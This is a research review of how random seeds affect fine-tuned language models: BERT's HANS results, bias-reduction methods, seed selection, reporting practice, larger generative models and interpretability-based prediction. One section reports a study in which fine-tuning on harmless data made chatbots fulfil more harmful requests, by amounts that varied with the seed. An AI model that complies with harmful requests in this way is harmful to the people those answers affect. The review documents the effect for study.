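The mean and standard deviation across runs are linked because accuracy must lie between 0 and 100%. If the mean is *m*, as a fraction, the standard deviation over many runs can be at most $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$. This limit is 29 points at a mean of 9.5%, 50 points at a mean of 54%, and zero at 100%. A method that brings every run close to 100% must therefore make the runs consistent. Raising the mean from near 0 to around 50% leaves room for a wider spread, and in *UNMASK* the standard deviation nearly doubled. Three runs are too few to show whether that increase is real. If both methods had the same true spread, standard deviations at least this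 unequal would occur 42% of the time.

Min and colleagues added a few hundred counterexamples to MultiNLI. On subject-object swaps, this raised mean accuracy and narrowed the spread between runs, all of which ended up near 100%. On relative clauses and joined nouns, mean accuracy rose but stayed well below 100%, so runs could still differ considerably. On passives, where all runs had previously failed alike, accuracy rose enough that runs could begin to differ.

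Weight averaging is a more direct attempt to make runs agree. Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2021) tested it in *How Emotionally Stable is ALBERT?* by fine-tuning ALBERT, a relative of BERT, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They trained ten models normally and ten with stochastic weight averaging, which saves the weights after each of the later passes through the data and uses their average as the final model.

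With one seed that did badly under both methods excluded, weight averaging raised mean accuracy on the development set from 94.6% to 94.8%, but the standard deviation also rose, from 0.32 to 0.47 points. The excluded seed's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 89.9% with averaging. On separate tests of skills such as handling negation, Khurana and colleagues found fewer errors overall with averaging, but models with different seeds still had their own distinct weaknesses. Each average uses weights from a single run, so if that run has learned a shortcut, the averaged model probably uses it too.

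Combining separate runs by majority vote should make results more consistent, but on HANS they could be consistently wrong, because the vote gets an item right only if most of the runs do. In the 100 runs, average accuracy was below 50% on all five non-entailed lexical-overlap constructions, so a vote over many runs would probably follow the shortcut on most of these items.

Showing that a method narrows the spread also takes many runs. Even if the scores are normally distributed, detecting a halving of the standard deviation with 80% power requires about 18 runs per method.

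### Choosing the best seed after testing

A researcher who trains several models may keep the one that scores best on HANS. With a standard deviation of 12 points, the best of three runs is on average 10 points above the mean, the best of five 14 points, and the best of ten 18 points. Comparing the best of ten runs of a new method with a single run of an old one would show an average gain of 18 points even if the methods were identical.

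Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, examined this practice in image classification. Certified robustness is the share of test images for which a program can prove that no change below a given size would alter the classifier's answer. Le and Cao trained ten small networks with different seeds on MNIST's handwritten digits and ten on photographs of Mars that may show frost. They tried to certify 100 images for each network.

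| Dataset | Standard deviation of accuracy | Standard deviation of certified robustness | Correlation between two halves of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 points | 20.5–28.9 points | 0.97–0.99 |
| Mars frost | 0.20 points | 4.9–11.8 points | 0.31–0.83 |

The ranges cover several sizes of image change. At one size, the best and worst MNIST networks were 83 points apart, although all ten classified about 99.5% of ordinary test images correctly. BERT models likewise had nearly equal accuracy on familiar data but differed widely on HANS.

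Le and Cao tested whether the seeds that do best on some images also do best on others by splitting the 100 images into two halves and comparing each network's results. On MNIST, the best networks on one half were also the best on the other, but on the Mars images, results on the two halves were often only weakly related. They conclude that choosing the best seed after testing amounts to tuning a setting on the test data, and that the chosen model may not keep its advantage.

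They also doubt that having more test images would help, but the Mars results suggest it might. Each half has only 50 images, so chance variation in the images alone can lower the correlation, and ten networks give only a rough estimate of it. On MNIST the correlation is nearly perfect, so the differences between networks are clearly real and more images of the same kind would not remove them.

Le and Cao list 11 papers that report improvements in certified robustness of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals. Le and Cao's own largest standard deviations exceed all of these gains, which is a good reason to ask for repeated runs but does not refute the gains. Le and Cao trained their networks with an ordinary loss, and results may vary less with the surveyed papers' methods, which are designed to improve certified robustness.

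HANS is closer to the MNIST case, because the variance between runs comes almost entirely from real differences between the models. Choosing the best run is therefore a reasonable way to get a better model for the constructions in HANS. But it doesn't show whether the training method is better, and the chosen run may be worse elsewhere. Among the 100 BERT runs, the cluster that did worse on lexical overlap did better on the constituent items. Anyone who selects a model with HANS therefore needs a test set that has other constructions and wasn't used for selection to measure the gain.

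### What a defensible report contains

*UNMASK* shows why scores for individual runs matter. The researchers tested a method that retrains only BERT's final layer, with a penalty that favors few nonzero weights. Its MultiNLI accuracy over three seeds was 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7%. With a single seed, the method could have appeared to lower MultiNLI accuracy by as little as about 5 points or as much as about 33. The researchers published all three scores and used a more stable version of the method for their main experiments.

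A report on a bias-reduction method can support its claim if it contains:

- **Every score for both methods.** Readers can then check for skew, compare runs with the same seed and apply their own tests. Failed runs belong in the list. Khurana and colleagues left their bad seed out of the main analysis but gave the complete results in an appendix.
- **A number of runs fixed in advance,** based on the smallest gain that would matter. Adding seeds until the result looks good is another way of selecting lucky ones.
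- **A baseline trained with the same recipe,** including batch size, number of updates and warm-up. A baseline copied from another paper can differ by more than the method's effect.
- **An interval for the difference between the methods.** Two standard deviations describe how much runs vary, but readers still have to work out how precisely the gain is known.
- **Separate results for entailed and non-entailed items,** with the spread for each HANS group, so that a shift toward "non-entailment" does not pass for better understanding.
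- **A statement of which data guided each choice,** including the method's settings, the checkpoint and the seed. Any set used for these choices is no longer an independent test.

Claims about BERT's pretraining procedure, as opposed to the released model, also require several pretrained copies and an analysis such as the Multi-Bootstrap.

Researchers can train fewer models by reusing published runs. Min and colleagues compared 15 new runs at each setting with the 100 existing ones. With a standard deviation of 12 points, this comparison has 80% power to detect a gain of about 9 points. Detecting a 10-point gain would take 13 new runs, compared with 46 in total if a study ran both methods itself. Reusing published runs works only if the new runs follow the same recipe in everything except the method being tested.

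## Repeated fine-tuning of larger and generative language models

Most of the evidence on HANS and fine-tuning seeds comes from BERT-base, a 2018 model. In the ten-seed study, the accuracy of RoBERTa and XLNet also varied far more on HANS than on MultiNLI.

Most current language models are larger and generate text. A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that fine-tuned a large generative model with many seeds and reported how much its accuracy varied on HANS or the stress tests. Most HANS results for such models are averages or come from single runs, and most studies with repeated runs measure other behaviors.

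### HANS scores of generative models

Newer models can score much higher on HANS. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* tested GPT-4o by prompting it without fine-tuning. GPT-4o got 91% of MultiNLI and 82% of HANS right, compared with 84% and 52% for BERT-base averaged over ten seeds. A prompted model has no fine-tuning seed, but the wording of the prompt is also an arbitrary choice, and the researchers tried only one template for each type of input. Adding a graph of each sentence's meaning raised the HANS score to 87% but lowered the MultiNLI score to 75%, because GPT-4o rejected entailment more often. As with the bias-reduction methods for BERT, a higher HANS score may partly reflect a shift toward "non-entailment".

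The models in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* did less well. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 MultiNLI pairs, merging "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label. The models scored 92% and 93% on ordinary pairs and above 99% on the entailed half of HANS, but below chance on the non-entailed half. Training that used a written warning against relying on shared words raised non-entailed accuracy by 8.3 points for LLaMA and 5.2 for Qwen. The researchers list three seeds but don't report the spread of HANS scores, so these gains could be within the variation between seeds.

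Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, report the spread of their results over several seeds. They studied distillation, in which a small student model learns to reproduce a larger model's predictions. Their students were a generative Qwen model with 494 million parameters and a 71-million-parameter version of DeBERTa, a successor to BERT. Their method adds paraphrases of the training examples and gives more weight to those on which the larger model's predictions stay the same.

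| Student | Training | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Ordinary distillation | 81.88 ± 0.50% | 51.69 ± 0.38% |
| Qwen | With paraphrases | 82.48 ± 0.20% | 52.79 ± 1.21% |
| Qwen | With weighted paraphrases | 83.21 ± 0.19% | 54.95 ± 1.68% |
| DeBERTa | Ordinary distillation | 82.02 ± 0.29% | 52.34 ± 0.57% |
| DeBERTa | With paraphrases | 85.31 ± 0.18% | 60.95 ± 1.30% |
| DeBERTa | With weighted paraphrases | 84.66 ± 0.27% | 61.45 ± 1.01% |

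After ordinary distillation, both students' accuracy was about as steady across runs on HANS as on MultiNLI. But their HANS averages are close to 50%, so they may be steady because every run follows the shortcuts. The paraphrases raised the average and widened the spread, which more than quadrupled for Qwen with the full method.

The same study found a pattern like BERT's in sentiment classification. Qwen students trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative scored 93.46 ± 0.54% on new film reviews but 74.57 ± 10.66% on product reviews by customers. DeBERTa students scored 87.29 ± 1.17% on the same product reviews, so the test set alone does not explain the spread. On this task, the new method improved both Qwen's average and its spread on product reviews, to 77.80 ± 2.29%, but its accuracy on film reviews fell to 90.11%.

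More training data also has mixed effects on average accuracy. With Kannangara and Dutta's method, Qwen's HANS accuracy rose from 53% with 5,000 training examples to 66% with 50,000. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) compared 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 examples and found that more data improved accuracy on familiar examples but not on unfamiliar ones. The two results do not conflict, because that study used different test sets.

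Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, used the model design closest to that of the BERT experiments. They added a randomly initialized classifier layer to Llama-2-7B and fine-tuned the model on up to 391,722 MultiNLI pairs. They then continued training on pairs that another Llama model had written, expecting MultiNLI accuracy to rise and HANS accuracy to fall. This happened from only one of six starting points. When they started from the model trained on all the MultiNLI pairs, HANS accuracy also dropped, but it fluctuated as the amount of new data grew. They report no repeated seeds, so they cannot tell whether these irregularities come from the data or from chance. Repeating their initial MultiNLI fine-tuning with many seeds would approximate the 100-run experiment with a generative model.

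### Ordinary accuracy and agreement in RoBERTa-large

Stable scores on ordinary test data are not guaranteed in larger models either. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests. They measured the consistency of two runs *A* and *B* as the share of *N* items that receive the same prediction from both:

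$$\mathrm{CON}(A,B)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[y_i^A=y_i^B\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the predictions match and 0 otherwise. Five runs give ten pairs, and the published figure is the average over these pairs. By this measure, the 100 BERT runs were 93.1% consistent on MultiNLI.

| Task | What the model decides | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Consistency |
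|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | Whether two questions are duplicates | 92.02% | 0.07 | 96.0% |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 94.53% | 0.16 | 96.8% |
| BoolQ | Whether the answer to a question is yes | 85.05% | 0.24 | 94.8% |
| RTE (GLUE) | Whether one text entails another | 84.04% | 0.47 | 92.8% |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same meaning twice | 68.40% | 2.83 | 79.1% |
| MultiRC | Whether a proposed answer is correct | 79.01% | 12.21 | 76.2% |
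| COPA | Which of two causes or effects is likelier | 73.20% | 12.83 | 67.6% |
| RTE (SuperGLUE) | Whether one text entails another | 69.60% | 18.22 | 71.8% |

Runs can have similar accuracy but differ on many individual answers. On QQP, two runs disagree on 4% of the 40,430 development items, or about 1,600. Yet the standard deviation of their accuracy corresponds to fewer than 30 items, because nearly as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

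On WiC, runs disagree on about a fifth of the items, although the standard deviation of their accuracy is less than 3 points. Zhou, Savova and Wang report a more extreme example from MRPC, a paraphrase task, in which two runs with about 90% accuracy each are both right on only 52% of items. That figure must be a mistake, since two runs with that accuracy must both be right on at least 80%.

The largest standard deviations probably come from runs that failed to learn. On MultiRC, recall (the share of correct answers that the model accepts) averaged 68%, with a standard deviation of 38 points. One run that rejected every answer and four that accepted about 85% of the correct ones would produce these figures.

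The two RTE results also show how much the training settings matter. Both sets of runs used about 2,500 training examples, the same batch size and ten passes over the data, but the unstable SuperGLUE runs used twice the learning rate. A researcher would notice such failures on ordinary development data, whereas the BERT runs that did poorly on HANS looked normal there. Zhou, Savova and Wang left out MultiNLI because they could not reproduce RoBERTa's original setup for it, and they used no challenge sets.

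### Cognitive biases in OLMo and T5

Generative models can behave differently from seed to seed even when their benchmark scores are nearly constant. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured 32 cognitive biases, such as a preference for keeping things as they are. For each bias, they compared a model's answers to neutral prompts with its answers to prompts designed to trigger the bias. To test for anchoring, for instance, they asked how much of a budget to allocate, either directly or after asking whether it should be more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, where positive values match the usual human bias and 0 means no consistent effect.

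One study examined whether biases come from the base model or from the instruction data. It fine-tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three seeds per combination. To save computing power, it used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

The table shows some of the largest changes in bias scores, alongside accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge:

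| Model and data | Measure | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | MMLU accuracy | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| | Status-quo bias | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 |
| | Negativity bias | −0.03 | −0.68 | 0.10 |
| T5, Flan | MMLU accuracy | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| | Endowment effect | 0.34 | −0.37 | −0.51 |
| | In-group bias | −0.04 | −0.08 | 0.67 |

The third OLMo run alone would suggest that the model prefers the status quo, while either of the other two would suggest the opposite. Most biases vary less than this one. Averaged over all 32 biases, the standard deviation across seeds is about 0.10 for OLMo with Tulu-2 and 0.13 for T5 with Flan. Itzhak and colleagues describe the variation as moderate and only slightly larger than on MMLU, but they compare it with scores on 17 MMLU subcategories, which vary more than the overall MMLU score.

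To reduce the effect of seeds, they averaged each bias score over the three runs and also took a majority vote on its direction. The averages correlated with the scores of the original, fully fine-tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, so they preserved only part of the original pattern.

They then treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and tested whether the models grouped better by base model or by instruction data. The silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.104 for base model and 0.028 for instruction data. Only the grouping by base model was statistically significant. The same pattern appeared in publicly available versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

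This supports the conclusion that biases follow the base model more than the instruction data, though even the grouping by base model is weak. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and pretraining text, so the experiment cannot show which of these matters. It also does not measure the effect of the pretraining seed, which would require pretraining the same base model several times with different seeds.

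### Harmful answers after ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a chatbot on harmless data can make it more willing to answer harmful requests. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined how much this effect varies between seeds. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and Alpaca, two general instruction datasets, after removing any questions about safety. They trained each of the four combinations with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled, as judged by another language model.

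All four combinations became substantially more harmful than their base models. The seed affected the size of this effect but not its direction. In the most extreme case, Llama scored between 0.73 and 0.82 after four passes through Dolly, depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests.

Part of such a range can come from the way the models generate answers. At a temperature of 0.7, a model picks each word partly at random, so the same model can refuse a request once and fulfill it the next time. If *H* is the measured score and *s* the trained model, the total variance is

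$$\mathrm{Var}(H)=\mathrm{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}[H\mid s]\big)+\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{Var}(H\mid s)\big]$$

The first term measures real differences between trained models, and the second measures how much one model's score changes when it answers again. Fraser and colleagues examined the second term by testing the same model five times at a temperature of 0.7, and found that scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for base models. To isolate training randomness, they tested all five seeds at a temperature of 0, where a model always picks the most likely word, and the scores still differed between seeds.

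The range of 0.73 to 0.82 comes from the tests at 0.7, where both sources contribute. With 440 requests and an average near 0.78, independent answer sampling can add a standard deviation of at most about 0.02. Sampling alone would then typically spread five scores over less than 0.05. Training randomness therefore probably widened the range, although this was the most extreme of many comparisons.

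Fraser and colleagues also trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions. Harmfulness then rose far less, and after one pass through Dolly it fell slightly, which suggests that new content in the training data causes most of the increase. Harmfulness varied between seeds, but ordinary performance may have varied too, because they did not measure how well any of the models performed ordinary tasks.

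### Unstable accuracy in a Greek reasoning model

Sometimes accuracy is the unstable measure. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned several large models to reason in Greek. They trained one of them, a Qwen model with 36 billion weights, three times on the same 59,107 examples, changing only the seed. They tested each run on 1,000 Greek questions in mathematics, common sense and logic:

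| Measure | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 76.2 | 68.7 | 76.4 |
| Logic score | 56.2 | 35.6 | 54.0 |
| Answers missing the requested final line | 10% | 41% | 3% |
| Greek share of the reasoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training recipe that they had measured in single runs, so they withdrew five conclusions. They estimated that detecting the largest of these effects, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per recipe. They retained one accuracy difference, of 6.9 points between recipes, which they had estimated from 15 separately trained models.

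They describe the variation from training as roughly twice the sampling error, which they put at ±3.4 points. Sampling error here means uncertainty from the choice of the 1,000 test questions. It does not include randomness in generating answers, because the models always output the most likely word. The factor of two is uncertain, since three runs are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

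The language of the reasoning stayed the same while accuracy changed, the reverse of the pattern in BERT. The language was stable partly because the share of Greek in it was already at its maximum in every run. The length of the reasoning has no such limit, but it also stayed fairly steady, at 132 to 152 words.

The logic questions are the part of this test closest to NLI, because the model must decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown given a set of facts and rules. For one training recipe, changing the seed reduced the share of true statements that the model recognized from 84.7% to 17.3% but barely affected its results on the other two labels. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute the drop to a greater tendency to answer "unknown", not to a loss of reasoning ability. BERT's runs on HANS likewise differ in how readily they answer "entailment".

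## Predicting from ordinary data which rule a run has learned

Accuracy on ordinary test data is a poor guide to how a run will treat unfamiliar inputs, but the model's internal workings might be a better one. Juneja and colleagues had already grouped BERT runs by their weights, but that method needs many runs for comparison. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried to predict a single model's behavior from how it processes ordinary data. They used small models and artificial tasks, so they knew the main candidate rules in advance and could check every prediction.

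### Counting and nesting

In their main task, a model classifies strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. The counting rule accepts a string if the totals match:

$$o(n)=c(n)$$

The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones along the way:

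$$o(j)\ge c(j)\quad\text{for every } j$$

| String | $o(j)-c(j)$ after each symbol | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 | Valid | Valid | Training and validation |
| `())())` | 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, −2 | Invalid | Invalid | Training and validation |
| `())(()` | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | Valid | Invalid | Out-of-distribution test |

The last string has three brackets of each kind, but its third symbol closes a bracket that was never opened. Half of the training strings satisfy both rules and half satisfy neither, so either rule classifies all of them correctly. All 1,000 out-of-distribution strings have matching totals but an improper order. A model that counts brackets gets 0% of them right, and a model that checks nesting gets 100%. The training data are more ambiguous than MultiNLI, which contains a few pairs that contradict the lexical-overlap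 heuristic.

Li and colleagues trained 270 Transformers, the same type of network as BERT, with 53,000 to 153,000 weights each. The models had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. The researchers trained each of these 18 combinations with every pairing of five sets of starting weights and three data orders. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on validation strings.

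### The rules the models followed

When Li and colleagues compared the models' outputs on the out-of-distribution strings, they found a counting cluster, a nesting cluster and an unexpected third group. Sixty-six models scored 0% because they followed the counting rule on every string. Twenty-eight scored 90% or more, and three of these followed the nesting rule on every string.

The unexpected group consists of 18 models that accept a string if its first symbol is an opening bracket. They score about 55%, because about 55% of the test strings begin with a closing bracket. All 18 have one layer and were trained without weight decay. On ordinary strings, this rule would be right only about three quarters of the time, so the models must use something better there. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training, and that the models suppress it on familiar strings but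 not on unfamiliar ones. Many one-layer models that ended up counting had the same 55% accuracy earlier in training.

Li and colleagues conclude that models either follow a rule or do not, with little in between. Their figures fit this well for one-layer models. But of the 180 models with two or three layers, about 130 scored between 10% and 90%, so most applied neither rule consistently.

Depth had a large effect. No one-layer model learned nesting, two-layer models tended to learn it, and three-layer models varied most. Weight decay favored counting in one- and three-layer models but nesting in two-layer models. The number of heads made no significant difference.

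The researchers measured the range of out-of-distribution accuracy across three sets of starting weights and across three data orders, holding the other settings fixed. The two ranges were similar. Changing either the starting weights or the data order commonly moved accuracy by at least 10 points, and in the most extreme cases by more than 90. Dodge and colleagues had also found that the two contribute about equally to variation when BERT is fine-tuned on a small dataset.

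### Attention heads that track nesting

An attention head gives each position in the input a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The bracket models produce their answer at an end-of-string marker, so Li and colleagues examined how much weight each head gives each bracket from that marker.

They call a position a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones at that point. In `())())`, the third, fifth and sixth symbols are violations. A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold separates its weights on the violations from its weights on the other symbols. Suppose a head gives the six symbols weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.25, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.30, and gives the remaining 0.05 to the markers. A threshold of 0.2 separates the violations from the other symbols, so the head tracks violations on this string. A head that gave every violation a lower weight than every other symbol would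 also track them.

A head is hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position. In ordinary data, both rules reject all such strings, because a properly nested string has no violations. The researchers can therefore identify hierarchical heads without using any string on which the rules disagree.

Most hierarchical heads belong to one of two types. Violation-detecting heads always favor violations. Sign-matching heads favor violations if the string ends on one and the other symbols if it does not. Of the models with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type, and 8% had both. No model had a hierarchical head in its first layer.

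### How well the heads predict the rule

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head got more than half of the out-of-distribution strings right. Of all the models that did so, 68% had such a head. Li and colleagues point out that a Transformer can also check nesting with nearly uniform attention, which may explain how the rest succeeded without one.

They then tested the predictor on models they had not used to fit it. The score is AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, which is 0.5 for guessing.

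| Information used | Random split of the models | Unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The attention statistics are 15 numbers that describe, for example, how concentrated a model's attention is. None of them is defined in terms of nesting, yet they predict the rule slightly better than the heads do. Someone with no theory of what the heads compute may therefore be able to get most of the predictive information.

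With a random split, the training settings alone predict the rule best. This comparison includes the 90 one-layer models, which are easy to predict because none has a hierarchical head or learned nesting. For the last column, the researchers tested each predictor on 30 models with the same depth and weight decay. Models in such a group differed only in width and seeds, and width has no significant effect, so the settings could hardly have predicted the rule better than chance.

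That column is the relevant one for fine-tuning seeds, since runs that differ only in seed share all their settings. An AUROC of 0.73 or 0.75 is useful for deciding which runs to test more closely, but too low to replace testing.

### Heads that work against the rule they predict

A pattern can predict a rule without helping the model apply it. To test whether the pattern helped, Li and colleagues removed it by making every head spread its attention evenly over all earlier symbols. They then tested the models again, grouping them by how their heads behaved on the out-of-distribution strings.

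Models with violation-detecting heads got worse at rejecting improperly nested strings, as expected if the heads helped, but models with sign-matching heads got better. Both types are about equally associated with the nesting rule, but sign-matching heads interfere with it. Averaging each head's attention over the test strings, or changing one head at a time, gave the same result. The researchers suggest that sign-matching heads are either a side effect of learning to nest or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

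The reversal depends on how the heads are grouped. Prediction from ordinary data requires grouping heads by their behavior on ordinary strings. With that grouping, removing the patterns tended to *lower* out-of-distribution accuracy for both types. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings consistently favored violations on unfamiliar strings, which may explain the difference.

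The same intervention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on ordinary and unfamiliar strings were weakly correlated (0.24). Part of a model can therefore matter on unfamiliar data even if disabling it doesn't change accuracy on familiar data.

Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetics, where researchers can use a link between red hair and tolerance of painkillers without knowing its cause. This is reasonable for prediction, but a sign that is not a cause doesn't show how to repair a model, and it may stop working when the training recipe changes.

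### Forming questions from statements

Li and colleagues repeated the study using the question-formation task that McCoy, Frank and Linzen had given to recurrent networks. They used 79 language models, each with about 19 million weights, that differ essentially only in their seeds. The training questions again fit two rules, moving the first auxiliary to the front or moving the main clause's auxiliary there, and the two rules give different answers on the test questions.

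The training procedure comes from *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024), which trained 50 seeds on each of several mixtures of sentences. All the models answered ordinary questions perfectly. None of the 50 seeds learned the main-clause rule when the training data had no clauses embedded in the middle of a sentence, but results varied by seed when the data was mixed. Runs that behaved stably on the unfamiliar questions followed one rule almost completely, while others fluctuated during training. For a run that fluctuates, the prediction may depend on when training stops, as BERT's HANS score does.

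For the 79 models, the predictive sign is a head in the first three layers that gives the main auxiliary more than 0.2 of its attention on at least 80% of ordinary sentences. Fifty-nine models have one. The published precision of 76% and recall of 85% imply these counts:

| | Head present | Head absent |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly follows the main-clause rule | 45 | 8 |
| Does not | 14 | 12 |

The head gives the right prediction for 57 of the 79 models (72%). Predicting the main-clause rule for every model would be right for 53 (67%), so the head adds little to a yes-or-no prediction. It is more useful for ranking models by how likely they are to belong to the main-clause cluster (AUROC 0.76). Disabling these heads changed accuracy on unfamiliar questions by less than one percentage point on average.

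It is also unclear what the heads detect. In every ordinary question, the main auxiliary is also the first one, so a head that detects the first auxiliary would pass the same test. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, illustrate this problem with an imagined translation system trained on data in which every doctor is male. A neuron that responds to these doctors could represent either "doctor" or "male", and only examples that separate the two can show which. They argue that an interpretation should be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict new behavior, and judge that none of four common families of methods yet meets all three standards.

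### Predictions for larger language models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 use language models' internals to predict how the models handle unfamiliar inputs, but most predict individual answers or compare different models.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predicted whether answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct were correct. In one task, the model decides whether a price lies between two limits. The researchers located the part of the model's internal state that carries an intermediate result, such as whether the price is above the lower limit. They then copied that part of the state from a new prompt into the model while it processed other prompts that it had answered correctly. If the output changed as the copied result implied, they predicted that the model's answer to the new prompt was correct.

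On familiar prompts, the copying method had an AUROC of 0.91, and a classifier trained on the model's internal state at the last word of the prompt had 0.96. Changing the currency symbol lowered the copying method's AUROC to 0.86 and the classifier's to 0.63. The copying method did best on eight of the ten kinds of changed input.

In Huang and colleagues' study, the causally relevant features were the best predictors, whereas some of the predictive heads that Li and colleagues found worked against the rule. The results are compatible because the tasks differ. Huang and colleagues studied one model, partly understood how it solved its task, and judged its answers one at a time. Their method requires the unfamiliar prompts, though not the correct answers. It could flag doubtful HANS answers, but it could not predict from MultiNLI alone which of two BERT runs will do better on HANS.

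The same limit applies to *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), in which de Varda, Pandey and colleagues gave 13 language models sums written in numerals and in words. Median accuracy was 87% with numerals but 36% with English words, 18% with Spanish and 7% with Italian. For each model, they found the 1% of units with the most influence on its answers to numeral problems, then measured how much it used the same units for problems written in words.

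Models with more overlap were more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), but the correlation for Italian was not statistically significant. The models range from 0.6 to 32 billion weights, so overlap and accuracy may both partly reflect general ability. Within a model, answers that made little use of the numeral units were almost always wrong, but heavy use did not guarantee a right answer, so failure was easier to predict than success. In the bracket task, by contrast, the presence of a hierarchical head was strong evidence for nesting, while its absence was weak evidence against it.

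Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, compared the components that gemma-2-2b uses for 64 kinds of addition problem, which differ in the number of digits. The model relied on different components when the longer number came first than when it came second, and its accuracy on the two versions sometimes differed by more than 20 points. This links inconsistent processing to inconsistent accuracy, but the study tested only one trained model, so it cannot show whether the link holds across seeds.

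The closest attempt to rank whole models from familiar data alone used image classifiers. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) scored how consistently a classifier uses the same internal pathways for a class across picture styles, such as photographs and paintings. Across 48 classifiers, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on a style left out of training, compared with 0.73 for ordinary validation accuracy. With only one training style, the score's correlation fell to between 0.39 and 0.52. The researchers fixed the random seeds and varied the architecture and training method, so they did not test whether the score can distinguish between runs that differ only in seed.

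MultiNLI's five training genres could take the place of the picture styles. But BERT does nearly as well on unfamiliar genres as on familiar ones, so comparing genres might not expose a shortcut that works in all of them.

### What a HANS version would need

No study from 2025 or 2026 among those found here predicts the HANS accuracy of separate fine-tuning runs from their attention patterns on MultiNLI. Such a study would have to estimate the accuracy itself, not which of two rules a run has learned. The bracket models learn one of two rules, which score 0% and 100%, but the 100 BERT runs of McCoy and colleagues have a wide spread of accuracies on the non-entailed lexical-overlap subset, and none comes close to following the correct rule consistently.

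There may also be no single correct rule to detect. When McCoy and colleagues added most kinds of HANS item to BERT's training data but withheld a few, BERT still correctly answered only 8% of the withheld items with joined nouns and none of the withheld passives. Learning to resist the shortcut in other constructions did not help BERT resist it in these two.

The internal sign would have to be visible in MultiNLI. Half of the ordinary bracket strings break both rules, so there are many examples for testing whether a head tracks violations. MultiNLI has only 261 training pairs that contradict the lexical-overlap heuristic. Researchers could examine attention on those pairs, or on the more common pairs where overlap and entailment go together. They could start with the heads that Bhaskar and colleagues found to connect repeated words. Since all 100 runs began with the same pretrained heads,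 the useful differences may lie in how the upper layers use the output of those heads.

The 261 pairs also provide a simple baseline, because a run's average loss on them might predict its HANS accuracy without any study of its internals. An attention-based predictor should do better than this, better than overall MultiNLI accuracy, and better than the weight-space clusters, whose correlation with HANS accuracy was 0.65. If a predictor has correlation *r* with accuracy, the standard deviation of its errors is

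$$12\sqrt{1-r^2}\ \text{points}$$

A correlation of 0.65 reduces the uncertainty about a run only from 12 points to about 9. Reducing it to 5 points would take a correlation of about 0.91.

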